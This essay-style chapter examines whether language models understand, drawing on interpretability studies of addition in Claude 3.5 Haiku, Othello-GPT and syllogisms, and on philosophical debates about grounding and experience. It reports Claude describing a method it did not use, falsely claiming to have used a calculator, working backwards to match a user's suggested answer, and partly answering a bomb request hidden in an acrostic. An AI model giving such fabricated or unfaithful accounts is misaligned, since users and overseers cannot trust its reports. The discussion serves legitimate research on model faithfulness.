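Studies differ on how language models do addition. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a generalised helix, and add by combining the helices for the two numbers much as the modular-addition circuit combines rotations. The helix is like a spiral staircase with ten steps to a turn, where the height of a step shows how large its number is and the direction it faces shows the last digit. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* cites a 2025 study in which Nikankin and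 colleagues found a "bag of heuristics" rather than memorised answers or the true rule.

These accounts may be more alike than they sound. A feature for sums near 92 and a feature for sums ending in 5 look like separate tricks when we examine them one at a time. If the model has such features for every size and every last digit, together they may form something like the staircase. But the studies examined different models, so the accounts may differ because the models do.

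### When the model explains its answer

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They traced the answer in that conversation too, and found the same size and last-digit features as before. Claude had described the school method, which is not the method that produced its answer.

The calculation and the explanation come from different things the model learned. Its paths for addition developed because they reduced prediction error on sums, while it learned to explain addition from training text in which people describe carrying. Training can improve both without making the explanation match the calculation.

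The explanation is therefore good evidence that Claude can state the school method, but not of how it reached 95. This differs from potemkin understanding, where a model defines a concept correctly and then misapplies it. Here the answer and the described method are both correct, so checking them for mistakes would not reveal that Claude used a different method.

The steps a model writes before its answer can be better evidence, because the model can use that text to reach the answer. But they can also mislead, which Anthropic gives as a reason for studying models' internal computations. The written steps may be the ones the model took, or they may be a plausible argument for a conclusion already settled. The researchers found examples of both in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, a trace of the model's internal computations showed it computing the square root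 of 64, consistent with its written steps. When a problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't calculate directly, it claimed to have used a calculator. It had no calculator, and the trace showed no sign of a calculation, though the tracing method can miss some.

In another version of the cosine problem, the user suggested that the final answer was 4. The model had to multiply the cosine by 5 in the next step, so it worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5, and reported a cosine of 0.8. When the researchers suppressed the features for "4" or for dividing by 5, the model moved away from 0.8.

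The researchers then changed the suggested answer. Anyone can run this test without looking inside the model. In the cosine problem, the model's working changed to reach whatever answer the user had suggested. In the square-root problem, the model always found that the square root of 64 is 8 and reached the correct result. If irrelevant hints change a model's reasoning, that reasoning is no evidence for its conclusion. If the reasoning stays the same, it has passed only this one test. For example, Claude might describe carrying digits in the same way whatever hint it received.

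### Mechanisms that compete

The two addition paths can work together because they supply different information. In other tasks, a sound mechanism competes with an unsound one. Beckmann and Queloz cite two 2025 studies of syllogisms, by Kim and colleagues and by Valentino and colleagues. A syllogism is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the premises are true. The researchers found a circuit that processes a syllogism's logical form correctly, but mechanisms that respond to the plausibility of the content can override it.

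For example, a model readily accepts that if all apples are edible fruits and all edible fruits are fruits, then all apples are fruits. It is less likely to accept that if all apples are vegetations and all vegetations are institutions, then some apples are institutions. But the two arguments also differ in form, because the first concludes "all" and the second concludes "some", which in modern logic follows only if apples exist. A cleaner test would keep the form the same and change only the terms, for example from whales, mammals and animals to whales, sofas and planets. If the model still accepted the second argument less often, the content would be the likely reason.

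A judge who finds the circuit for logical form can conclude that the model has a procedure for recognising valid syllogisms, but not yet that its answers depend on that procedure. Midway through training, for example, the modular-addition network had formed the rule but still relied on memorised sums.

Othello-GPT contains many local rules. Beckmann and Queloz cite a 2024 analysis by Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, who found a rule that updates certain squares only when a player moves to A4 and particular neighbouring squares are occupied. Other parts of the network detect patterns that make a move legal. "Clock neurons" track how far the game has progressed and favour moves more common late in a game, such as those on the edge of the board.

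A person who knows how discs flip can apply that one rule anywhere on the board, but a rule that covers only A4 doesn't help at H5. Othello-GPT can represent the position accurately and use that representation to choose moves, while working out much of the position from such single-square rules. If the analysis is right, the model has factual understanding of the board but much weaker principled understanding of how discs flip.

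### Separating recitation from reasoning

These examples come from single tasks, but Beckmann and Queloz also describe a method that Merullo and colleagues (2025) used to sort the components of whole models. It measures loss curvature, which is how sharply a model's average loss rises after a slight change to particular weights.

Suppose a researcher tests a model on 1,000 passages. Changing one set of weights raises the loss by 0.1 on every passage, so the average rises by 0.1. Changing another set raises the loss by 5 on one memorised passage and doesn't affect the others, so the average rises by only 0.005. Because curvature here depends on the average loss, the second set counts as low-curvature despite its large effect on the memorised passage. Weights that the model uses for many inputs tend to have high curvature.

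When Merullo and colleagues removed low-curvature components, the models became much worse at reciting text word for word and answering factual questions from memory, but largely kept their ability to reason logically and answer questions about a text they were given. The researchers conclude that they had separated shared, reusable structure from recitation and brittle behaviour.

This is good evidence that one model contains different kinds of mechanism, but curvature measures how widely a model uses a mechanism rather than how sound the mechanism is. A habit of accepting plausible conclusions could have high curvature if the model applies it to many arguments. A link between Marie Curie and physics could have low curvature because few texts mention her, even if the model has properly connected the two concepts. A judge therefore can't treat high curvature as a sign of understanding or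 low curvature as a sign of its absence.

### Whether the mixture undermines trust

Beckmann and Queloz compare a language model to a huge committee whose members differ widely in expertise and mostly work alone. They think this weakens the trust that understanding normally justifies. When people understand a subject well, a few principles guide their answers to many questions, so we can expect them to cope with new ones. They can also notice that they are relying on a shortcut and override it. With a model, we can't tell even from broad success whether it used a few principles or many shortcuts. If researchers do find a principled circuit, other mechanisms may still have more influence on the model's answer.

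Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that people also rely on shortcuts. Psychologists have found that people are more willing to accept an invalid argument if its conclusion is believable. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* goes further and argues that much, perhaps most, human understanding is piecemeal. A physicist catching a ball relies on a rough feel for how balls move instead of solving Newton's equations. That feel works on Earth but would probably fail on the Moon. The paper still counts this as understanding.

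That seems right, so shortcuts don't rule out understanding. But this doesn't restore the trust, because trust depends on having some idea where the shortcuts fail. We have long experience of how people go wrong, and the physicist could probably tell us that she would struggle on the Moon, but a model's shortcuts may fail where nobody thinks to look.

Beckmann and Queloz set a high standard for models. They quote Einstein on explaining the most facts from the fewest axioms, but he was describing the aim of science. Many people add up bills reliably without trying to unify arithmetic. Trust in everyday tasks should depend on whether a person or a model can catch a bad shortcut in time.

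### Signs of control, and their limits

Whether a model can detect its own shortcuts depends partly on how its mechanisms interact. According to Beckmann and Queloz, these mechanisms sometimes activate or suppress one another but seem to lack central control.

Claude 3.5 Haiku has one check of this kind. Its "can't answer" features are active by default when a user asks a question, and features for familiar people and topics suppress them. When researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the name was unfamiliar and Claude replied that it couldn't say. When they artificially activated the features for familiar people and known answers, it named a sport, apparently at random.

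The check is crude because it can respond to a familiar name even when the model doesn't have the answer. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous one that he didn't write. Some of the familiarity features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them enough, Claude declined to answer.

Another example also shows parts of a model working independently. Researchers asked Claude to put together the first letters of several words, which spelled "BOMB", and explain how to make one. Separate groups of features each promoted some of the letters, so Claude wrote the word without first representing it as a whole. As a result, it began to answer a request it would normally refuse, and stopped only at the start of the next sentence.

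A stronger form of coordination would be what cognitive scientists call a global workspace, a shared space whose contents many specialised processes can use. If a language model had one, its mechanisms would be less isolated than the comparison with a committee suggests. But the workspace would not necessarily control which mechanism the model follows, since it could share the output of a plausibility shortcut as widely as that of a circuit for logical form. To show central control, researchers would need to find something in the model that selects the sounder mechanism when the two conflict, and show that disabling it makes the model follow the shortcut more often.

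### Why success and failure occur together

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* argues that models' understanding is often real but fractured. A model captures many real regularities, each reliable within a limited range, but doesn't unite them under a few principles. The paper offers this as an answer both to people who doubt that models could succeed at such hard tasks without understanding and to people who doubt that they could fail at such easy ones if they had any.

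The paper calls this the Fractured Understanding Hypothesis and gives three reasons to expect it. Large networks are flexible enough to fit their data piecemeal. Training improves them in small steps, which may reach a set of local rules before a general one. Once those local rules predict well, training puts little pressure on the network to replace them. Modular addition was an exception because a simple rule existed and weight decay kept pushing the network towards it.

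The hypothesis matters for testing. Success on some questions is evidence about the rest if one rule produces all of a system's answers, but success in one area may be no evidence about another if separate rules produce them.

The paper also describes a way to measure how far a system has got beyond memorising. Let D be the data, H a hypothesis about them, and L the length of the shortest description. The hypothesis compresses the data if

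L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D)

where L(D | H) is the length of whatever still needs describing once we have H. This suits mixtures well, because H can be a rule and the remainder can be its exceptions. As a crude illustration, suppose that a method for all 10,000 two-digit sums takes as much space as 100 stored answers, and gets 300 sums wrong that the system has to store separately. The total is 400 entries instead of 10,000. With 9,000 exceptions it would be 9,100, which is barely better than a complete table. Compression alone isn't enough, as the paper points out, because a shortcut that works only on the training data compresses them too.

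The evidence for the hypothesis is uneven. The paper works through four small systems, including a modular-addition network and Othello-GPT, and finds real understanding in each. For fragmentation, it relies mostly on other people's studies, and it says that language models need separate treatment. The hypothesis could also explain any result if we attribute every success to the understanding and every failure to the fractures. It becomes informative when someone uses it to predict where a particular model will fail.

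### Four questions for a mixed case

A judge can turn these points into four questions:

1. **Which mechanism handles this input?** The judge should trace the answer and then intervene, because an active feature may contribute nothing. She shouldn't rely on the model's own account.
2. **How often does that mechanism prevail?** The informative cases are those where the mechanisms would give different answers.
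3. **Where does it fail?** The judge should use what she knows about the mechanism to predict particular errors, and then look for them.
4. **How narrowly must the claim be worded?** It should cover only the inputs and conditions for which the answers to the other questions hold.

An invented example shows why the second question needs conflicting cases. A model judges 100 syllogisms. In 50 of them, logical form and plausibility point to the same answer, and the model gets 49 right. In the other 50 they conflict, and it gets 30 right. A model that ignored logical form could do just as well on the first 50, so only the conflicting cases help to separate the two mechanisms. In those cases, the model gives the answer that fits the logical form just 60% of the time, compared with its overall score of 79%.

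If the judge can't look inside the model, she can still collect conflicting cases and check whether the predicted errors occur. But she has to word her claim more cautiously, because a mechanism she hasn't thought of might produce the same pattern.

### The verdict on addition

On the first question, the size path and the last-digit path work together for 36 + 59. The last-digit features were also active in texts with no plus sign. In a table of astronomical observations, the feature for last digits 6 and 9 was active when a period of about 39 minutes started at minute 6, so the next number was 45. It was also active in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the publication year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the features for 6 and 9 with those for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

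That intervention is strong evidence that the feature does what its label suggests, and that Claude uses addition for more than written sums. Researchers still don't know how the model recognises that a reference or a table calls for addition.

The second question is harder to answer because the two paths rarely compete. The alternative to using them is recalling a stored answer, which the model might have for very common sums such as 50 + 50. A judge could test for this by changing the last-digit features on a large sample of sums. If the model is using the last-digit path, the last digit of its answer should change to match, whereas the change should have less effect if the model is recalling a stored answer.

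For the third question, the mechanism predicts that if the size estimate is too far out, the answer should have the right last digit but be wrong by ten. Errors scattered across all the digits would suggest that something else had gone wrong. Long numbers should also be harder, because the estimate can be about 5% out for a sum of 95 but only about 0.005% out for a sum near 95,000. The model would need more paths to fix the digits in between. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* reports that language models make more mistakes as numbers get larger, but the study it cites is from 2019.

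The fourth question then gives different verdicts for different claims about Claude 3.5 Haiku when it answers without written working:

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| It has functional understanding of two-digit addition. | Depends on how reliably it answers the 10,000 sums, including those in unfamiliar settings. |
| It has principled understanding of how last digits add in longer numbers. | Well supported, because the same digit pairs serve many sums and an intervention changed the answer as predicted. |
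| It has principled understanding of one-digit addition. | Not supported, because for these sums the digit pairs are simply stored answers. |
| It has principled understanding of addition in general. | Not supported, because the size path is approximate and may not extend to long numbers. |
| It adds by carrying. | Contradicted by the trace, although it can describe the method. |

The second and third verdicts concern the same features. A stored table counts as memorisation or as part of a rule, depending on the target.

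The verdict may change if the model writes out a long sum column by column. Later steps can then use the carried digits in the text, and the model may really be adding by carrying. A judge would have to trace that computation separately and check that changing a carried digit changes the total.

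## Whether understanding also requires contact with the world or experience

The verdicts on Claude's addition depend on how it answers, what its features represent and what happens when researchers change them. Some philosophers think a system could pass every test of this kind and still understand nothing. In their view, its symbols must also be connected to the things they stand for, or the system must experience something. Chen and colleagues treat both as further requirements that an account based on inner models or on abilities can include.

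### The Chinese Room

John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) contains the best-known argument that running a program isn't enough. Searle imagines that he is in the Chinese Room himself. He knows no Chinese, but an English rule book tells him which characters to send out in reply to those that come in, and identifies the characters only by their shapes. The book is so good that people outside take him for a native speaker. He does everything that a computer running the same program would do, and he doesn't understand a word. Searle later stated the argument as three premises:

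1. A program consists of rules for manipulating symbols by their form alone.
2. Minds have contents, which means that thoughts are about things.
3. Manipulating symbols by their form isn't enough to give them content.

He concludes that running a program isn't enough for having a mind, and so isn't enough for understanding.

Searle's rule book could contain compact rules that work for any message, rather than a table of stored replies like Blockhead's. Finding such rules in a model therefore doesn't answer his argument.

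According to the systems reply, Searle is one part of a larger system that includes the rule book and his notes, and the whole system understands Chinese. After all, no single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the book, do every step in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese.

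This answer is weaker than it looks. Suppose someone asks Searle in English what he likes to eat, and he says steak. Someone else asks in Chinese, and he follows the memorised rules and writes the characters for "dumplings" without knowing what they mean. The Chinese answers seem to express preferences that aren't his. His failure to understand them doesn't show that nothing running in his head does, just as his ignorance in the room didn't show that the whole room understood nothing. But the systems reply doesn't show that anything in his head does understand them.

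Another of Searle's points is harder to answer. The part of him that speaks English knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the supposed Chinese part knows only which shapes follow which. Counting the book and the notes as part of the system doesn't connect any of its symbols to hamburgers. One could put the program in a robot with a camera, but Searle replies that the camera would only send more symbols into the room.

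### The octopus and the coconut catapult

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raised a similar difficulty for language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They imagine two English speakers, stranded on neighbouring islands, who exchange messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers the messages itself.

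Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between linguistic expressions and communicative intents, or what speakers want to get across. They argue that the octopus can't learn this relation because it has access only to the expressions. They also predict that if a castaway asks how to build a coconut catapult, the octopus won't be able to give a suitable reply, because it has never come across the objects involved.

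In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out that language models often answer such questions plausibly, so they retell the story so that the castaways may never notice the change. The octopus's messages still seem to get their meaning only from the people who read them. This version is consistent with the success of language models, but it no longer predicts any failure, so better answers can't count against it.

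The argument also depends on how cleanly we can separate expressions from the world. People write that the Golden Gate Bridge is orange partly because it is orange, so text contains a lot of evidence about bridges. But a reader who knew no language might be unable to use that evidence. Stevan Harnad made this point in 1990 by imagining someone who tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more unfamiliar characters.

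### Word statistics as a rival explanation

Titus (2024), in *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding*, argues from what best explains a model's behaviour. Under her Functioning Criterion, a system has semantic understanding only if the meanings of its states help causally explain how it works and what it does. She offers a simpler explanation of language models, the Statistical Hypothesis. People use words meaningfully, so the patterns in which words occur correlate with their meanings. A model that tracks only those patterns will therefore also produce text that looks meaningful.

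One of Titus's examples involves a famous mistake in human reasoning. People who read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, tend to judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In 2017, Bhatia found the same pattern in programs that learn vector representations of words from text. The vector for Linda's description was closer to the one for "feminist bank teller" than to the one for "bank teller". Bhatia suggested that similar representations might explain the human judgment. Titus replies that descriptions like Linda's occur more often with the word "feminist", so the programs can match people's answers without any sensitivity to what makes someone a feminist.

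That is convincing for word vectors. For larger models, Titus accepts that interventions on a network could provide better evidence, but she knew of none on GPT-3 or ChatGPT. The study she examined used a version of BERT that researchers had trained on labelled examples of the structure they were looking for. She also asks researchers to show that an explanation based on meaning is better than one based on word statistics.

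Othello-GPT shows how they might do this. When researchers edited its internal representation of the board into a position that no legal game could produce, it predicted the moves that would be legal there. No sequence of moves in its training data leads to such a position, so the result is hard to explain by which moves usually follow which, but easy to explain if the model's internal state represents the squares. This evidence comes from a game rather than from English, and nobody has tested a large language model's concepts as thoroughly. But it shows that training on prediction can produce more than Titus's simpler explanation allows.

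Titus also thinks that a representation meaning *dog* plausibly has to bear some relation to dogs. Interventions can't test for that relation, because changing activations shows what a representation does inside the network but not whether it is about dogs.

Adding pictures doesn't automatically supply this relation. A dollar bill has square corners, but it may look like a trapezium in a photograph taken at an angle. Titus argues that an image model learns which patterns in pictures go with the caption "dollar bill", and these patterns may not be properties of dollar bills.

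### How a word reaches the thing it names

Researchers use "grounding" for several different connections, and Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five:

- Referential grounding connects a representation to something in the world.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects it to sensations or movements represented in the same system.
- Relational grounding connects it to other words.
- Communicative grounding consists of speakers working out a shared use of a word.
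- Epistemic grounding connects a word to stored information, such as a database.

They argue that only referential grounding addresses the problem. Connecting the word "coconut" to a camera image of a coconut links two representations, but it doesn't explain what links the image to actual coconuts. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but thinks the problem remains unsolved.

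A person can refer to something without ever having seen it. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, discuss the philosopher Saul Kripke's account of how this works. Someone who has only heard Richard Feynman's name in conversation, and knows only that he was a famous physicist, can still talk about Feynman because the name reached them through a chain of speakers that leads back to him. Chen and colleagues report that some philosophers say the same of language models. The people who wrote the training text were connected to Napoleon or to strawberries, so a model that learned from their text is connected too, though less directly.

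Kripke's account requires each speaker in the chain to intend to use the name as the previous speaker did, a condition that language models may not meet. A person who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark does not meet it. If a language model has no intentions, something else has to make its word "Napoleon" refer to the emperor.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think a system's history can make its representations refer to things in the world. On their account, a representation refers to something if it carries information about that thing through a causal connection and was selected for carrying that information. Training can select representations this way, so a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge would refer to the bridge if training had kept the feature because it tracked the bridge.

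One can object that training to predict text rewards a model for tracking words about the bridge, whether or not they are true. Further training on people's judgments matters to their argument because, if people prefer true answers, a model can be rewarded for matching the world as well as for matching text. However, Titus notes that when OpenAI trained InstructGPT this way, the share of truthful answers on one test doubled, but nearly all the gain came from replies such as "I have no comment". The training seems to have taught the model when to avoid answering, which is not the same as tracking the truth.

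That result concerns one early model. In a later blog post about *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that models have since become more multimodal and are more often part of systems that use tools. A model that looks up today's tides gets its answer from a source that changes with the sea. The claim of contact with the world then applies to the model and its tools together, and the model alone may lack that contact.

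### What a credit score is about

Cappelen and Dever apply the same approach to an imaginary bank program, SmartCredit. It gives a customer called Lucie a score of 550, and the bank refuses her a mortgage. Lucie wants to know what makes "550" a statement about her creditworthiness. The bank can show her about 150,000 connections between the program's neurons, but these don't answer her question. Cappelen and Dever compare this to studying the fibres of a banknote to find out why it has value. The banknote's value depends on how people use it, and what the score is about likewise depends on the program's relations to things outside it.

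Cappelen and Dever take a theory of human reference and remove the parts that apply only to humans. In Kripke's account, a name often starts with someone pointing at a thing and naming it. SmartCredit doesn't point at anything, but its programmers trained it on past customers labelled "high risk" or "low risk", and penalised it when its output differed from the label. Cappelen and Dever propose that this training makes its "high risk" output refer to the property of being high risk.

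The details of training can change what a system's output means. Suppose a programmer called Pat made up some of the customers in SmartCredit's training data and labelled them as she thought best. SmartCredit's output might then mean "high risk" or "someone Pat would consider high risk".

The choice of penalty also matters. Suppose SmartCredit gives one high-risk customer a 0.01 probability of being high risk, and another a probability of 0.001. The Brier score, a common measure, penalises these errors by 1.960 and 1.996, an increase of less than 2%. The logarithmic score, also common, penalises them by 2 and 3, an increase of 50%. If SmartCredit often makes extreme errors about bitcoin speculators, the logarithmic score more strongly rewards treating them differently from other customers. Its output might then mean "high risk or a bitcoin speculator".

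Cappelen and Dever choose between such meanings by picking the one that would give the program's users the most knowledge. This rule is sensible for a bank, but it makes the meaning depend partly on those users. Coelho Mollo and Millière look for meaning that doesn't depend on an interpreter. Anyone who objected that the octopus's messages have meaning only for their readers will probably find Cappelen and Dever's account less satisfying.

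Neither account shows that a system understands anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière say they make no such claim, and *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what referential grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. Grounding does determine what a representation must match to be correct. But a person who knows only Feynman's name and profession can refer to him while understanding almost nothing about him.

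### Two patients and one internal state

Chen and colleagues use an example to isolate what a causal history adds. An AI therapist has learned about a patient, Alex, from a series of conversations. It has never met Alex B., who is so similar to Alex that conversations with her would have left the system in exactly the same internal state. Some people will want to say that the system understands Alex but not Alex B. They can't base this on its representations or abilities, because those would be the same whichever of the two it had talked to.

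Chen and colleagues trace the idea to Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, a planet where the liquid in the rivers looks and behaves like water but is a different substance. When people there say "water", they mean their own liquid, even if everything in their heads is the same as in ours.

The system's history determines whom its representation is about. Suppose the system represents the patient as living alone, and Alex's sister then moves in with her. The system is now wrong about Alex, although the same representation would still be true of Alex B. Without the history, we would have no reason to call the representation mistaken.

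But the history doesn't make the system a better therapist. If Alex B. came in tomorrow, the system would have advice ready that suited her as well as it suited Alex before her sister moved in. So it seems best to treat history as something a judge needs to identify whom the system understands, but not to assess how well it understands them.

History can also settle what an arbitrary label means. If an image classifier outputs "class 949", one can examine which pictures produce that output. One can also find out that the training pictures for that class showed strawberries, and that the people who labelled them were referring to strawberries.

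Some AI systems are connected to the world more directly than others. Chen and colleagues suggest that a system trained on both images and text plausibly has a better connection to strawberries than one trained on text alone. Developers also train models on text written by other models, which can improve performance but weaken the connection to the world. Doing this repeatedly can make models irreversibly worse, because each round takes them further from the original data.

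A history requirement need not count against copies. Cappelen and Dever consider a network that learns from photographs of ducks in Oslo and that someone then emails to a computer in Austin. They ask whether the copy belongs to the same chain of reference as the original. It seems natural to say it does, since it inherits its weights from a network that learned from ducks, much as a speaker inherits a name.

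A network that comes to have the same weights by chance is a harder case. Anyone who makes history a strict requirement has to say that this network has no representation of ducks, even though it sorts ducks from geese equally well.

Requiring causal contact also makes little sense for some things that can be understood. Numbers don't cause anything, so nobody has a causal connection to the number 95. Chen and colleagues suggest that for a virtual world or a game such as Othello, contact with the virtual things themselves would be enough.

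### Grief, love and arithmetic

People who say that understanding requires experience may mean that one has to have experienced the thing in question, such as grief, or that one has to have the feeling of understanding, as when a proof suddenly makes sense.

The claim that understanding something requires experiencing it is strongest for emotions. Chen and colleagues cite the philosopher Stephen Turner's example of a mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is. The mother means that the girl hasn't yet had the experiences that go with the word, not that her vocabulary is wrong. Similarly, it's plausible that understanding a grieving person means putting oneself in their place, which requires some sense of what grief is like.

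On the other hand, a counsellor who has never lost a child may have learned from many bereaved parents which remarks hurt and when people want company. Someone who has lost a child may wrongly assume that everyone grieves as they did. Experience therefore doesn't guarantee an understanding of someone else's grief, and a good deal of understanding seems possible without it. But the counsellor may not know what the loss feels like, and it's hard to see how anyone could understand that without having felt something similar.

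Chen and colleagues also mention the possibility that experience might be needed only to produce the understanding. Perhaps people can build a good inner model of love only by being in love, but their understanding consists of the model rather than the feeling. A machine that built an equally good model from letters and novels would then understand love too. Someone who thinks the feeling is part of the model will deny that the machine's model could be as good.

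Imagination raises a similar question for physical facts. Someone may know that the Sun has about 1,300,000 times the volume of the Earth, and still learn something from seeing the two represented by a bowling ball and a peppercorn. Some philosophers think that this gives a deeper understanding, or a different kind that only conscious beings can have. But the person can already work out from the number that the Sun is about 109 times as wide as the Earth, since 109³ ≈ 1,300,000. The picture makes the difference vivid, but it doesn't let them infer anything more about the two sizes.

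The case that understanding requires experience is weakest for arithmetic. People don't feel the sum of 36 and 59 the way they feel grief, so the only experience that could be relevant is the feeling of understanding, which is unreliable. People often feel sure they understand something and then find they can't explain it. Someone who adds correctly and can explain the method understands addition even if they feel nothing in particular while doing it.

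The requirement is also hard to apply because researchers have no agreed way to measure experience. Defays reports that in February 2026 ChatGPT answered "No" when asked whether it understood its own text. That answer is poor evidence because developers train such systems not to attribute consciousness to themselves. A model's claim to feel grief would also be poor evidence, since it can learn such sentences from people's writing.

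Chen and colleagues also describe how people value a sympathetic message less once they learn that an AI wrote it. People may want sympathy from someone who feels it, so this reaction doesn't show that the system misunderstood them.

### Other ways to divide understanding

Defays builds his four forms of understanding partly on the work of Chalmers and of another philosopher, Holger Lyre, who separates causal, functional and social grounding. The schemes overlap with the forms used here as follows:

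| Defays's form | Lyre | Chalmers | Closest form here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referential: linking words to things | Causal | None | None, though conceptual and factual claims are about things |
| Inferential: linking concepts to each other | None | Explanatory | Conceptual, and partly principled |
| Pragmatic: grasping intentions and acting suitably | Functional and social | Use-based | Functional |
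| Experiential: having lived through something | None | None | None |

Chalmers's third kind, the feeling of understanding, isn't in the table because Defays's experiential form is about experiencing the thing understood rather than feeling that you understand it. A person who has nearly fallen on ice has the experience behind the word "slippery", whether or not they felt that they understood the word.

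The pragmatic form includes recognising what other people believe and want. Functional understanding includes this only if its target is people, so a system can have functional understanding of the tides without it. The inferential form doesn't distinguish between a model that derives an explanation from a rule and one that has memorised the explanation. Principled understanding is mainly meant to make that distinction.

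Defays credits language models with a weak form of referential understanding because they build internal models of the world. For example, a model trained only on text drew a recognisable sheep with simple drawing commands, and ChatGPT advised putting the heavier, flatter objects at the bottom of a stack that included a book, a laptop and nine eggs. His other examples are Othello-GPT and a program that learned from melodies to represent how notes are related in pitch.

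By the definitions used here, Othello-GPT's internal board representation is evidence of factual understanding, but it takes a further argument to show that the representation refers to Othello. Two people could play a game with the same rules by turning over cups on a tray, and their lists of moves would look just like those from Othello games. The network's representation would fit the cups equally well. If it represents Othello and not the cup game, this must be because its training data came from Othello.

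### Which verdicts would change

None of these requirements affects functional understanding, because its definition mentions only what a system does. They can change the other three verdicts, depending on the target:

| Added requirement | Conceptual | Factual | Principled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something more than running a program | Fails for every target | Fails for every target | Fails for every target |
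| Access to what speakers intend | Fails for the meanings of words | Fails for what a text reports | Unchanged for arithmetic |
| Behaviour that is explained by meaning | Fails if only word statistics matter | Fails if only word statistics matter | Mostly unchanged, because ablation already tests whether the rule matters |
| A causal connection to the target | Fails where there is no connection | Fails where there is no connection | Can fail for gravity, but not for arithmetic |
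| Experience of the target | Fails for what grief or love is like | Unchanged for most facts | Unchanged |
| A feeling of understanding | Fails for a system without experience | Fails for a system without experience | Fails for a system without experience |

The conclusion that Claude has principled understanding of how last digits add would therefore be wrong only if understanding required either a feeling of understanding or something more than running a program. Judging whether Claude understands a grieving user would also require deciding whether its representation is about that particular person, and whether what must be understood includes what the grief feels like.
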